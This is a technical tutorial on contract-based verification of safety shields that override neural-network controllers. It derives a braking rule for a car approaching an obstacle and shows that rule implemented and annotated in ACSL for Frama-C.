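# Contract-Based Program Verification for the Safety Shields Around Learned Controllers

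## Safety shields, learned controllers and contracts on code

A safety shield is a small conventional program that stands between a learned controller and the machine it steers. It checks each command before it takes effect and replaces any that are unsafe. Learned controllers, usually neural networks, get their behaviour from training rather than written rules, so engineers can seldom predict everything they will do. A shield gives engineers a smaller program to focus on, but errors in its code can let unsafe commands through.

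Deductive verification is one way to check a shield's code. A developer writes a specification next to each function, stating what it requires and what it must achieve, and a tool tries to prove with mathematical logic that the code meets this specification for every allowed input. Developers without training in formal methods find these tools hard to use. Whether they could still specify and verify a real shield depends on what the shield has to do and what developers must do to use the tools.

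### Why learned controllers resist proof

A learned controller turns sensor readings into an action, such as a steering angle or an acceleration. Its neural network multiplies the inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Training sets the weights. In reinforcement learning, for example, the controller tries out actions, and training makes those that earn a higher reward more likely. Engineers can penalise unsafe actions in the reward, but as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains, even a fully trained controller may choose one.

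A neural network's arithmetic is easy to read, but the program text doesn't contain the reasons behind it. In hand-written code, a branch or a loop exists for a reason that the programmer can write down for a prover to use. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two tiny networks of identical shape. The first has weights of 0, 1 and −1, and a line of algebra shows that it returns the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so a reader might guess that it approximates the maximum too, but it returns 0.07 for −5 and −3. These networks have only three hidden neurons each, while working networks can have millions of parameters.

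It can also be unclear what to prove. Nobody can write down exactly which pictures show a dog, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Requirements for controllers are easier to state, for example "the car never hits the wall". But this requirement applies to the network and the car together, so a proof needs a plant model, meaning equations for how the physical system responds to commands. Such proofs take a lot of computation in the worst case. Detailleur and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, recall that deciding whether a controlled system settles down is in general NP-hard even when the network has a single neuron, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

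Ordinary software verifiers do badly on neural network code. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran eight automatic C verifiers on 912 problems with expected answers, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems and an incorrect one on 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The tools, such as CBMC and ESBMC, work without function contracts, so these figures do not measure contract-based verifiers. Using contract-based verifiers would be difficult for a different reason, because somebody would have to write useful statements about what holds between one layer and the next.

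Specialised verifiers do much better, and can prove properties of some learned controllers. Eight teams entered the 2025 round of the field's yearly competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) summarise in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one leading tool, covers how to certify the stability and safety of some learned controllers together with their plant. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists scalability and the narrow range of expressible properties as open challenges.

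Rounding is another problem, because most of these tools model exact real arithmetic, while the computer rounds. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, the function x / (|x| + 1), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 for 15 and a slightly smaller number for an input slightly above 15. They write that in whole networks, such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs.

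### Switching, correcting and raising an alarm

A shield avoids these difficulties by treating the network as a black box. The main argument for this approach, from Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, is that the safety proof concerns only the shield, so it gets no harder as the controller grows more complex and does not have to be repeated when the controller changes. They call the general practice of keeping a system safe in this way during operation "runtime assurance", and add that it does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

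Their opening case shows why an alarm is not enough. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded and the instructor shouted over the radio, but the student could not respond. Then the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up. The main controller here was a human, but the arrangement is the same around a neural network. A monitor checks whether a property currently holds, and on its own it can only raise an alarm. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) draws the same distinction between a monitor and runtime assurance, which also needs a backup and a condition for switching to it.

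The classic design with such a backup is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces to the problem of trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, describe its three parts: an advanced controller, which may be a neural network; a simple, verified fallback controller; and switching logic that decides which of them is in charge. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues set out as an algorithm, each control cycle runs as follows:

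1. The shield reads the current state x and the command u that the learned controller wants.
2. From the plant model F it predicts the next state, F(x, u).
3. If that state lies in the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe, the shield passes u on unchanged.
4. Otherwise it sends the fallback controller's command.

Other shields replace u with the closest command that satisfies a safety constraint. Hobbs and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem that minimises ‖v − u‖² over the available commands v, subject to a(x)·v + b(x) ≥ 0, where a and b come from the plant model and the safety requirement. Suppose the network commands a car to accelerate at 1.0 m/s² when the safe maximum is 0.3. A Simplex shield hands over to the fallback controller, which may brake hard, while a correcting shield sends 0.3. A monitor that only raises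 an alarm lets the 1.0 through.

Some authors reserve "shield" for mechanisms that act on individual commands and call Simplex "switching". In the broad sense both are shields, because both check a command and can replace it.

Engineers disagree about whether switching or correcting shields behave better. Hobbs and colleagues associate switching with chatter, which is rapid back-and-forth in the commands, and say the correcting design behaves more smoothly but requires more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) attributes chatter to the correcting filters instead. It criticises Simplex because a cautiously drawn recoverable set leaves the advanced controller little room.

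A Simplex shield is often easier to verify than a correcting shield, because its code can consist of a prediction, a comparison and a branch. A correcting shield often contains a numerical optimiser, with loops and a lot of rounding. A designer can make this code easier to verify by checking the optimiser's answer against the constraint before using it, and falling back if the check fails. The safety proof can then rely on the check.

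Either way, the guarantee depends on certain components being correct. Maderbacher and colleagues complain that many papers on Simplex take a verified fallback controller and correct switching logic for granted.

### Contracts, frame clauses and loop invariants

A function contract has a precondition, which states what the function requires of its caller, and a postcondition, which states what it guarantees on return. Here is one for a function that computes the absolute value of a number, in ACSL, an annotation language for C. The annotations are written as comments, so the compiler ignores them.

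```c
/*@ requires x > INT_MIN;
    ensures \result >= 0 && (\result == x || \result == -x); */
int abs(int x) { return x >= 0 ? x : -x; }
```

The precondition excludes INT_MIN, the smallest value an `int` can hold. On a 32-bit machine that is −2,147,483,648, and its negation is one more than the largest `int`.

A frame clause lists the memory that a function may change:

```c
/*@ requires \valid(p);
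    assigns *p; */
void reset(int *p) { *p = 0; }
```

Omitting a function's frame clause can make a proof fail. *A Lesson on Verification of IoT Software with Frama-C*, by Blanchard, Kosmatov and Loulergue, gives an example that sets a global variable x to 3, calls a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and asks the verifier to confirm that x is still 3. The proof fails because the verifier looks only at the called function's contract, not its body, and without a frame clause it has to assume that the call may have written anywhere. Adding `assigns \nothing` makes the proof succeed. In a shield, the same omission could prevent the verifier from ruling out that a logging routine overwrites the speed limit.

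Loops need an annotation of their own, because a verifier cannot run through every possible number of passes. A loop invariant is a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. Take a function that sets i to 0 and counts up to a number n, where the precondition says that n is not negative:

```c
/*@ loop invariant 0 <= i <= n;
    loop assigns i; */
while (i < n) i++;
```

When the loop ends, its condition is false, so i ≥ n. The invariant guarantees i ≤ n, so i = n. The verifier can derive this only by combining the two facts. To prove that the loop ends, the developer adds a loop variant, here n − i, which decreases on every pass and never drops below zero.

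### From annotated code to a verdict

The verifier reads the code and its annotations, then works backwards from each postcondition through the function's statements to compute what must be true beforehand. This method is called weakest-precondition calculus. At a function call, the verifier must prove the called function's precondition and may then rely on its postcondition and frame clause. At a loop, it must prove that the invariant holds at the start and that each iteration preserves it. Users can also have the verifier add checks for runtime errors such as arithmetic overflow and invalid memory access.

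Each of these demands becomes a proof obligation, a logical formula that must hold for the program to count as correct. For a negative x, the contract of `abs` yields among others:

- if x > INT_MIN and x < 0, then −x ≥ 0;
- if x > INT_MIN and x < 0, then −x ≤ INT_MAX, the largest value an `int` can hold.

A simplifier proves the easy obligations. The rest go to an SMT solver, such as Z3 or Alt-Ergo, which is an automatic prover for formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data. The solver negates the obligation and searches for values that make the negation true. If it shows that none exist, the obligation holds.

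"Proved" therefore means that the statement holds for every input the precondition allows, under the assumptions the tool was running with. *Deductive Program Verification with Frama-C*, a university course by Frade, shows how much those assumptions matter. When the tool is run on `abs` without the precondition, it proves 3 of 3 goals. With checks for runtime errors switched on, it proves only 3 of 4 for the same code, because it must now also prove that the code doesn't overflow at INT_MIN.

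A failed proof means the solver found values that break the formula, or gave up and answered "unknown". A timeout means the solver reached its time limit, which doesn't show whether the formula is true. The developer can't immediately see from any of these outcomes what is wrong. Frade lists an error in the code, an error in the specification, a missing annotation and complexity as possible causes, with remedies that range from a longer timeout to a proof by hand in an interactive proof assistant. The course's binary search, a standard routine for finding a number in a sorted list, initially has seven unproved obligations. Most are proved once the developer supplies loop invariants and a variant, but one comes from a real defect, because the sum of two positions in the list can overflow.

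Several tools work along these lines.

- Frama-C is a platform for analysing C programs with ACSL annotations, and its WP plug-in carries out the deductive proofs.
- SPARK is a subset of the Ada language, with contracts as part of the language, for high-integrity software.
- Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and its compiler translates the verified code into languages such as C# and Java.
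- Why3 has a specification language of its own and passes proof obligations to many different provers, a service that Frama-C and SPARK also use.
- Viper is an intermediate language and toolset that tracks which code has permission to access which memory, and Prusti builds on it to verify Rust programs.
- Verus also verifies Rust, with specifications in a syntax close to Rust's own.

### Neighbouring techniques

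System engineers also use the word "contract" for agreements between whole components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends assume-guarantee contracts of this kind. For example, a camera-based perception component might assume certain sensor quality and environmental conditions, and guarantee that its distance estimates stay within some error. Such contracts can be probabilistic, and the paper treats them as documentation of assumptions and intended properties, not as guarantees in themselves. A function contract, by contrast, concerns the values of program variables, and a verifier can prove from the code that it holds. Both kinds apply to a shield's inputs. The shield may need its distance reading to be within half a metre of the true distance, which no analysis of its C code can establish.

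*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes model checking, another related technique, as the exhaustive verification of programs or of models of them. A model checker searches the possible states automatically, typically without loop invariants from the user, but the search can become impractical when the number of states explodes. Model checking can also help to build a shield. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports shields for environments with billions of states, but warns that real applications may demand far more.

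Frama-C can also translate many ACSL annotations into ordinary C checks that run with the program. Blanchard and colleagues recommend this for code that nobody has time to prove. Each check covers only the execution in which it runs, and in their examples a failed check aborts the program. Aborting is useful on a test bench, but a shield that aborts in a moving car creates a new hazard.

### Three separate difficulties

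Three difficulties stand between a developer and a shield with a useful proof, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

The first is learning to use the tool, including its annotation language, loop invariants and uninformative "unknown" results. Frade calls finding suitable invariants the main difficulty with loops and warns students that it may take some experience.

The developer must next state the right property, because a verifier proves what the developer wrote, which may not be what the developer needed. Blanchard and colleagues show a contract for the maximum of two numbers that requires only a result at least as large as both, so a function that always returned INT_MAX would pass. A more dangerous version of this mistake is easy to make with shields. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which satisfies the property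 "the car has not hit the wall" even though braking can no longer prevent the collision.

The last difficulty is measuring the quantity the property describes. A safety property may concern the true distance to the wall, while the shield reads a monitored quantity, perhaps an estimate from a camera. Zheng and colleagues point out that some properties depend on hidden physical states or on the future, so no monitor can check them directly. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a safety filter that shares a corrupted camera stream with the planner can fail along with it. Even if a developer masters the tool, states the right property and proves every obligation, the car could still hit the wall if the distance reading is two metres too long.

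## What has to be proved before a shield makes a system safe

A shield runs once in every control period, so engineers usually describe the system around it in discrete time, as a sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. A state holds whatever matters for the machine's next move, such as its position and speed. In period k the shield sends a command uₖ, the surroundings add a disturbance wₖ, such as a gust of wind, and the plant model f gives the next state:

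xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

Nobody knows the disturbance in advance, so the designer fixes a set W of disturbances that the system has to withstand.

The safe set S contains every state that satisfies the safety property, for example every state in which a car has not hit the wall. The recoverable set R is a subset of S and is paired with a fallback controller b. For every state x in R and every disturbance w in W, the next state f(x, b(x), w) must also be in R. The fallback controller can therefore keep the system in R forever from any state in R.

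The shield follows the Simplex cycle described above, with the disturbance added. It passes the learned controller's command u if f(x, u, w) lies in R for every w in W. Otherwise it sends b(x).

### Safety by induction

Suppose the system starts in R. Take any period k and assume that xₖ lies in R. If the shield passes u, its check guarantees that the next state lies in R, whatever the disturbance. If it sends b(xₖ) instead, the next state lies in R because the fallback controller never takes the system out of R. By induction, every later state lies in R. Since R is part of S, the system never leaves S.

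The learned controller only supplies the command u, and the argument works for any u. The conclusion would therefore hold even if the controller were badly trained or replaced by a random number generator.

A shield removes the network from the safety proof. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, attempt the same kind of proof without a shield, so they have to deal with the network itself. They look for a condition that holds at the start, is preserved by every step and implies safety, where each step includes the network's calculation. When they checked the network and its environment together, every network larger than two layers of 56 neurons ran into their one-hour time limit. By splitting the check into a network part and an environment part, they handled two layers of 1,024 neurons in seconds.

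If a shield checks only the state, its designer needs slightly more information, namely the full range of commands that the learned controller can issue. In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) prove a similar theorem for a robot-programming framework whose decision module runs every Δ seconds and does not inspect individual commands. While the learned controller is in charge, the module switches to the fallback controller unless the system would stay safe for the next 2Δ seconds under any possible commands. Looking ahead 2Δ seconds lets the fallback controller take over before the system can leave the safe set. Because the check covers every possible command, the designer does not need to know how the learned controller chooses among them.

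The learned controller must also have no other route to the motors and brakes, and no way to delay the shield or overwrite its memory. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) presents a safety argument for a correcting shield around a neural flight controller, and the argument explicitly relies on every command from the network passing through the shield. The system must also start in a state from which the shield can keep it safe. If somebody switches the shield on when the car is already too close to the wall to stop, the base case of the induction fails.

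### Choosing the recoverable set

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that inertia and delays can make a violation unavoidable before the fallback controller takes over. The shield therefore checks the next state against R, not just S.

Hobbs and colleagues call the largest recoverable set the viability kernel. It is hard to compute for complicated systems, so designers often use a smaller set and accept more interventions. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) describes a shield that computes reachable states while the system runs. For an inverted pendulum, this made the verifiable region more than twice as large as it was under an earlier method.

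The form of R also matters for writing contracts. If R is a formula, such as an inequality between speed and distance, the developer can copy it into a contract. Many systems have no convenient formula, so their shields simulate the fallback controller for a few seconds ahead and check that the simulated path stays safe and ends in a small set of states that the designer already knows to be recoverable. The simulation code contains a loop, so it needs an invariant. Hobbs and colleagues also point out that checking a finite number of points on the path does not strictly prove that the system stays safe between them.

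### A car approaching a stationary obstacle

A car driving straight towards a stationary obstacle has a recoverable set with a simple formula. Let d be the gap in metres and v the speed in metres per second. The car doesn't reverse, so v is never negative. The safe set is d ≥ 0. The shield runs every T = 0.1 s, and the car accelerates at no more than A = 2 m/s². The fallback controller brakes fully, which always slows the car by at least B = 5 m/s² until it stops.

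At a deceleration of B, the car needs v/B seconds to stop and covers v²/(2B) metres in that time. The recoverable set therefore contains the states with

v²/(2B) ≤ d.

At 20 m/s this means a gap of at least 40 m. Hobbs and colleagues give the same boundary for a vehicle with B = 1 and identify the set as the viability kernel.

To see that braking preserves this condition, suppose the car brakes for one period at a constant rate β, where β ≥ B, and is still moving at the end. It covers s = vT − βT²/2 metres, and its new speed is v′ = v − βT. Squaring the new speed gives v′² = v² − 2βs, and dividing by 2B gives

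v′²/(2B) = v²/(2B) − (β/B)s ≤ v²/(2B) − s ≤ d − s.

The first inequality holds because β is at least B, and the second because the car started in R. The new gap is d − s, so the car is still in R. If the car stops before the period ends, it covers v²/(2β) metres, which is at most v²/(2B) and so at most d. The car then has zero speed and a gap of zero or more, so it is still in R. The braking rate can vary, because as long as the car slows at a rate of at least B, its braking distance shrinks at least as fast as the gap.

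When the shield passes a command, the worst case is full acceleration for the whole period. The car then covers vT + AT²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + AT, from which it needs (v + AT)²/(2B) metres to stop. A command may therefore pass if

d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

At 20 m/s the right-hand side is 2 + 0.01 + 40.804 = 42.814 m. Any gentler command leaves the car with a larger gap and a lower speed, so the worst case covers it. Because the car only moves forward, a gap of zero or more at the end of a period rules out a collision during that period.

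Small mistakes in this rule can cause collisions. Suppose the developer forgets about acceleration and requires a gap of only vT + v²/(2B), which is 42 m. A car with exactly that gap may then accelerate fully for one period, which leaves it 39.99 m from the obstacle at 20.2 m/s. Even if it then brakes at B, it hits the obstacle at about 2.9 m/s. If the shield checks only that the car is in R now, and not that it will still be there one period later, it lets the car accelerate at a gap of 40 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 5.3 m/s.

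Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, arrive at the same distance in a different form:

v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + vT)

They require the gap to be strictly larger than this, because they count touching the obstacle as a collision. Their proof also covers robots that drive along circular arcs. They carried it out in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, a logic that can describe a control program and physical motion together.

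The rule treats every command as if it were full acceleration. A less cautious shield could use the commanded acceleration instead of A. At 20 m/s with a gap of 42.5 m, a command of 1 m/s² needs only 42.406 m, so this shield would allow it, whereas the worst-case rule makes the car brake. But the designer would then have to guarantee that the engine never delivers more than the commanded acceleration.

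### Four obligations

The induction is about a mathematical model, but a real shield is a program that reads sensors in a real car. To carry the conclusion over, somebody has to establish four things:

1. The code meets its contract. For every reading and every command, the program returns what the postcondition promises, for example full braking whenever the gap is too small.
2. The contract preserves R under the plant model. If the state lies in R and the shield's output satisfies the postcondition, the next state f(x, u, w) lies in R for every w in W.
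3. The model covers the real system. Whatever the real car does in one period, f gives the same result for some w in W.
4. The monitored quantity is close enough to the true state. The shield's readings are never wrong by more than its check allows for.

A contract verifier can prove that code meets its contract. But if a developer writes the faulty 42 m rule into both the code and the contract, the verifier will still prove that the code meets the contract. The mistake shows up only when somebody tries to prove that the rule preserves R.

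An unnecessary precondition can also weaken the result. If the contract assumes that the state lies in R, the proof doesn't cover what the shield does outside R, where a slippery road could put the car. A better contract also requires full braking outside R, even though braking may no longer prevent the collision.

A proof that the contract preserves R needs the plant model, which is not part of the C program. For a system as simple as the car, the developer can write the model into the annotations:

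```c
/*@ predicate R(real d, real v) = 0 <= v && v*v <= 10*d;

    lemma braking_keeps_R:
      \forall real d, v;
        R(d, v) && 0.5 <= v ==>
        R(d - 0.1*v + 0.025, v - 0.5); */
```

A lemma is a statement that the verifier proves separately and can then use in other proofs. This one covers a period of braking at exactly 5 m/s², in which the car loses 0.5 m/s and travels 0.1v − 0.025 metres. The proof expands (v − 0.5)² to v² − v + 0.25. Because v² ≤ 10d, this is at most 10d − v + 0.25, which is ten times the new gap. Similar lemmas would cover a car that stops during the period, stronger braking and commands that the shield lets through.

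Controllers with more variables need a more elaborate approach. In *Control software analysis, part II*, Feron and Alegre (2008) write the controller and the plant as two programs that exchange measurements and commands. They annotate the lines of both programs with the sets of combined controller and plant states possible at those points. The sets are ellipsoids, and the combined state has four variables. Their calculation assumes exact arithmetic, which they acknowledge is false for real computers.

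Khalife, Garoche and Farhood (2025), in *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code*, deal with rounding and with uncertainty about the plant. They write the plant as ghost code, which the verifier reads and the compiler ignores, so the controller's own code stays unchanged. They describe uncertainty with constraints. For example, suppose two quantities p and q are related by q = δp, where δ is an unknown factor between −α and α. The proof doesn't require the value of δ, because q² ≤ α²p² holds throughout that range. This constraint may allow behaviour that is physically impossible, but it excludes nothing that can happen. Khalife and colleagues used this method to prove that a hovercraft with four thrusters and a rotating system with two masses stay within calculated bounds.

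Such proofs mostly require expertise in control theory. Khalife and colleagues calculate their ellipsoids by solving matrix inequalities, and a developer who has just learned ACSL could not be expected to do that. *Verifiable Control System Development for Gas Turbine Engines* (2013) proposes that the control engineer attach a stability proof to a diagram of the controller, and that tools turn the proof into ACSL annotations on the generated C code.

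Another option is to prove the two obligations with different tools. Mitsch and colleagues mention an earlier project that used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify that a C program implements a particular obstacle-avoidance algorithm. In that project, the argument about how the robot moves was only an informal one on paper. Mitsch and colleagues' own proof covers the motion but not the C code. They describe the two results as complementary, but such results can be combined only if both proofs use the same rule and the same assumptions, and somebody has to check that they do.

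No annotation can prove that the model covers the real system. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², a car that starts braking at 20 m/s with 40 m to go hits the obstacle at about 8.9 m/s, even though every proof about the code and the model is still valid. The obstacle might also move. Mitsch and colleagues calculate that an obstacle approaching at a speed of up to V requires an extra distance of V(T + (v + AT)/B). If V is 10 m/s, the car in the example needs another 41.4 m, which nearly doubles the required gap.

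The evidence for a model comes from engineering work. For their flight controller, Rowanhill and colleagues call for model reviews and more detailed simulations to support the equations of motion. To support the disturbance model, they call for a table of limits, a literature review and expert review. A program can also check the model against reality during operation. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) derives such checks from a verified model and allows for imprecise actuators and sensors. Such a check can reveal that a car's brakes are weaker than the model assumes, but perhaps only after the car is too close to an obstacle to stop.

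Sensor accuracy is an assumption as well. The true gap is not a program variable, so a developer has to introduce a ghost variable to mention it in a contract. A precondition can then state that the reading exceeds the true gap by at most, say, half a metre, and the shield can subtract that amount from each reading. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) likewise includes a limit on estimation error in its safety theorem, and Desai and colleagues assume that their state estimators are accurate within bounds.

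### Properties that extend over time

A postcondition can refer to the return value and, through the keyword `\old`, to values from before the call, as *AutoACSL* (2026) explains. This is enough to specify how a single call changes a value. For example, *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) gives a contract for a function that counts a timer up or down depending on a condition. But a postcondition cannot refer directly to what happened ten calls ago or will happen ten calls later.

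A control program usually runs in an endless loop, so it has no final result to specify, but a contract can still express that something is always true. *Credible Autocoding of Fault Detection Observers* (2013) puts a contract on the body of the loop and makes the precondition and the postcondition identical. If both conditions are that the system is in R, the contract requires every pass that begins in R to end in R. By the induction at the beginning of this section, a system that starts in R is then in R after every pass.

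To prove that a system meets a deadline, a verifier has to track elapsed time as well as the system's physical state. *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, by Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, considers two connected water tanks. If the level in the right-hand tank falls to 0.12 m, it has to reach 0.3 m within 30 time units. A level of 0.1 m is acceptable just after the drop but not 30 time units later, so the level alone does not show whether the system has broken the rule. The paper translates the requirement into an automaton, a simple machine with its own states, so that a missed deadline becomes a state the system must never reach.

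In a contract, a ghost variable can store this history. Suppose a car has a stop button, and braking must begin at most three periods after somebody presses it:

```c
//@ ghost int age = 0;

/*@ requires 0 <= age <= 3;
    assigns  age, pressed, brake;
    ensures  0 <= age <= 3; */
void control_step(void) {
  /* read the button and choose the command */
  /*@ ghost if (brake) age = 0;
            else if (pressed || age > 0) age = age + 1; */
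}
```

If the car doesn't brake in the period when somebody presses the button, `age` becomes 1, and it rises by 1 in each further period without braking. A fourth such period would make it 4 and violate the postcondition. So if the contract holds for every call, the car never misses the deadline.

To prove the contract, the verifier has to show that the program brakes whenever `age` is 3 at the start of a call. The program can't use `age` to decide when to brake, because `age` is a ghost variable and, as *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software* (2024) notes, ghost variables may not affect the program. The program therefore needs its own counter, and the contract must state how the two counters are related. The ghost counter is still useful because it expresses the requirement independently of the program's own bookkeeping, which may contain errors.

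*An experimental Study using ACSL and Frama-C* (2015) reports a similar problem in avionics software. The requirements mentioned a working condition that the module stored in an internal variable, but the specification was in a separate header file where this variable was not visible. The study represented the working condition with a ghost variable and used assertions inside the function to tie it to the internal variable.

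These counters measure time in periods, not seconds. *Verifying Embedded C Software with Timing Constraints using an Untimed Model Checker* (2011) adds timer variables to a program and increases them at each function call by the longest time the function can take. Assertions then check that the timers stay within their limits. The paper uses a model checker, but contracts could use the same kind of timer. The longest running times are inputs to the proof, so somebody has to determine them separately for the actual processor.

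A requirement without a deadline is harder still. One example is the requirement that the learned controller eventually get control back after the shield intervenes. No finite run can violate this requirement, because however long the fallback controller has been in charge, the learned controller might still regain control in the next period. Desai and colleagues include a requirement of this kind in their framework but note that their safety theorem doesn't depend on it.

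The car shows why safety does not imply recovery. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 41 m, which is 1 m more than its braking distance. If it brakes at exactly 5 m/s², it keeps this 1 m surplus as it slows. The shield requires a surplus of 1.4(0.01 + 0.1v) metres before it passes commands again, where v is the car's speed in m/s. This requirement falls below 1 m when the car has slowed to 7 m/s, so the learned controller regains control after 26 periods, or 2.6 seconds. A car that starts with no surplus also stays safe, but it stops right at the obstacle. The shield then never passes another command, because it requires a surplus of 1.4 cm even at a standstill.

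To prove recovery, a developer can look for a quantity that decreases every period and cannot decrease forever, like a loop variant. Speed works here, because full braking reduces it by at least 0.5 m/s per period, so a car at 20 m/s stops within 40 periods. This proves only that the car stops, and under the worst-case rule it may stop with too little surplus and stay stuck. The less cautious rule, which uses the commanded acceleration in place of A, avoids this. A stopped car needs no surplus for a command of zero acceleration, so the shield passes that command even when the car is right against the obstacle. The contract would also need ghost variables for the plant's speed and gap, because the program only issues the brake command, and the plant model has to establish that the car slows down.

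## A braking shield in C, annotated and verified step by step

The car's braking rule fits into a short C program. The shield receives a list of distances to obstacles, the car's speed and the learned controller's command. One function finds the smallest distance. A second function applies the rule and either passes the command on or brakes.

The program uses whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problems of floating-point code. Distances are in millimetres, speeds in mm/s and commands in mm/s². With T = 0.1 s, A = 2 m/s² and B = 5 m/s², the rule derived above becomes

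d ≥ v/10 + 10 + (v + 200)²/10,000.

Multiplying by 10,000 and expanding the square removes the fractions:

v² + 1400v + 140,000 ≤ 10,000d.

At 20,000 mm/s the left-hand side is 428,140,000, so the car needs 42,814 mm, the same 42.814 m as before. A program that divided by 10,000 instead would be slightly wrong, because C discards the remainder of an integer division. At 10 mm/s the rule requires 15.41 mm, but the division gives 15, so the shield would accept a gap of 15 mm.

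```c
/*@ predicate clear(integer d, integer v) =
      v*v + 1400*v + 140000 <= 10000*d; */

/*@ requires 1 <= n;
    requires \valid_read(gap + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns  \nothing;
    ensures  lowest: \forall integer j; 0 <= j < n ==> \result <= gap[j];
    ensures  entry:  \exists integer j; 0 <= j < n && \result == gap[j]; */
int min_gap(const int *gap, int n) {
  int m = gap[0];
  /*@ loop invariant index: 1 <= i <= n;
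      loop invariant lowest_so_far: \forall integer j; 0 <= j < i ==> m <= gap[j];
      loop invariant entry_so_far:  \exists integer j; 0 <= j < i && m == gap[j];
      loop assigns i, m;
      loop variant n - i; */
  for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    if (gap[i] < m) m = gap[i];
  return m;
}

/*@ requires 1 <= n;
    requires \valid_read(gap + (0 .. n-1));
    requires \valid(cmd);
    requires \separated(cmd, gap + (0 .. n-1));
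    requires 0 <= v <= 45000;
    requires \forall integer j; 0 <= j < n ==> 0 <= gap[j] <= 200000;
    assigns  *cmd;
    ensures  brake: (\exists integer j; 0 <= j < n && !clear(gap[j], v))
                      ==> *cmd == -5000;
    ensures  pass:  (\forall integer j; 0 <= j < n ==> clear(gap[j], v))
                      ==> *cmd == want; */
void shield(const int *gap, int n, int v, int want, int *cmd) {
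  int d = min_gap(gap, n);
  if (v*v + 1400*v + 140000 <= 10000*d)
    *cmd = want;
  else
    *cmd = -5000;
}
```

The predicate `clear(d, v)` means that a gap of d is large enough at speed v. The arrow `==>` means "implies", and words such as `brake:` are labels the developer chooses. If any gap is too small, the postcondition `brake` requires full braking, written −5000. If every gap is large enough, the postcondition `pass` requires the shield to leave the learned controller's command, `want`, unchanged. The annotations use the type `integer`, which, unlike C's `int`, has no largest value (Mentré, *Practical introduction to Frama-C*), so arithmetic inside an annotation cannot overflow.

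*WP Plug-in Manual* (Baudin, Bobot and colleagues, 2026) lists the proof obligations that Frama-C's WP plug-in generates for each annotation. A postcondition generates one obligation, a loop invariant generates two, and a precondition generates one at every call of the function. The shield is an illustration, and the failures described below follow from these rules and the logic of the code.

### Valid memory

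As the `abs` example showed, WP checks for runtime errors only when run with the `-wp-rte` option. Without it, WP prints the warning "Missing RTE guards", as Baudin and colleagues show. A developer verifying a shield should always use this option, and the rest of the example assumes it.

The clause `\valid_read(gap + (0 .. n-1))` guarantees that the program may read all n entries of the array. If the developer removes it from `min_gap`, the memory-access goals for reading `gap[0]` and `gap[i]` fail with the result "Unknown" or a timeout. If the developer removes it from `shield` instead, the failure appears at the call, because the prover can no longer prove the precondition of `min_gap`. Mentré gives an example of an invalid access in which a short program writes one entry past the end of an array. The variable stored next to the array then has the value 4 or 3, depending on the compiler's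 optimisation setting.

The shield writes to `*cmd`, so it needs the stronger clause `\valid(cmd)`. Without that clause, the obligations for both assignments to `*cmd` fail. Using the stronger clause for the array would be a mistake, because it would exclude distances in read-only memory. Frade gives an example of this mistake, in which WP cannot prove a call that passes the address of a constant to a function that only reads it.

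`min_gap` needs the clause `1 <= n` because an empty array has no `gap[0]`. If n is 0, the range from 0 to n − 1 is empty, so `\valid_read` guarantees nothing. Without the clause, the obligation for reading `gap[0]` fails. The invariant `index` also fails, because i starts at 1 and n may be 0.

### Separate input and output

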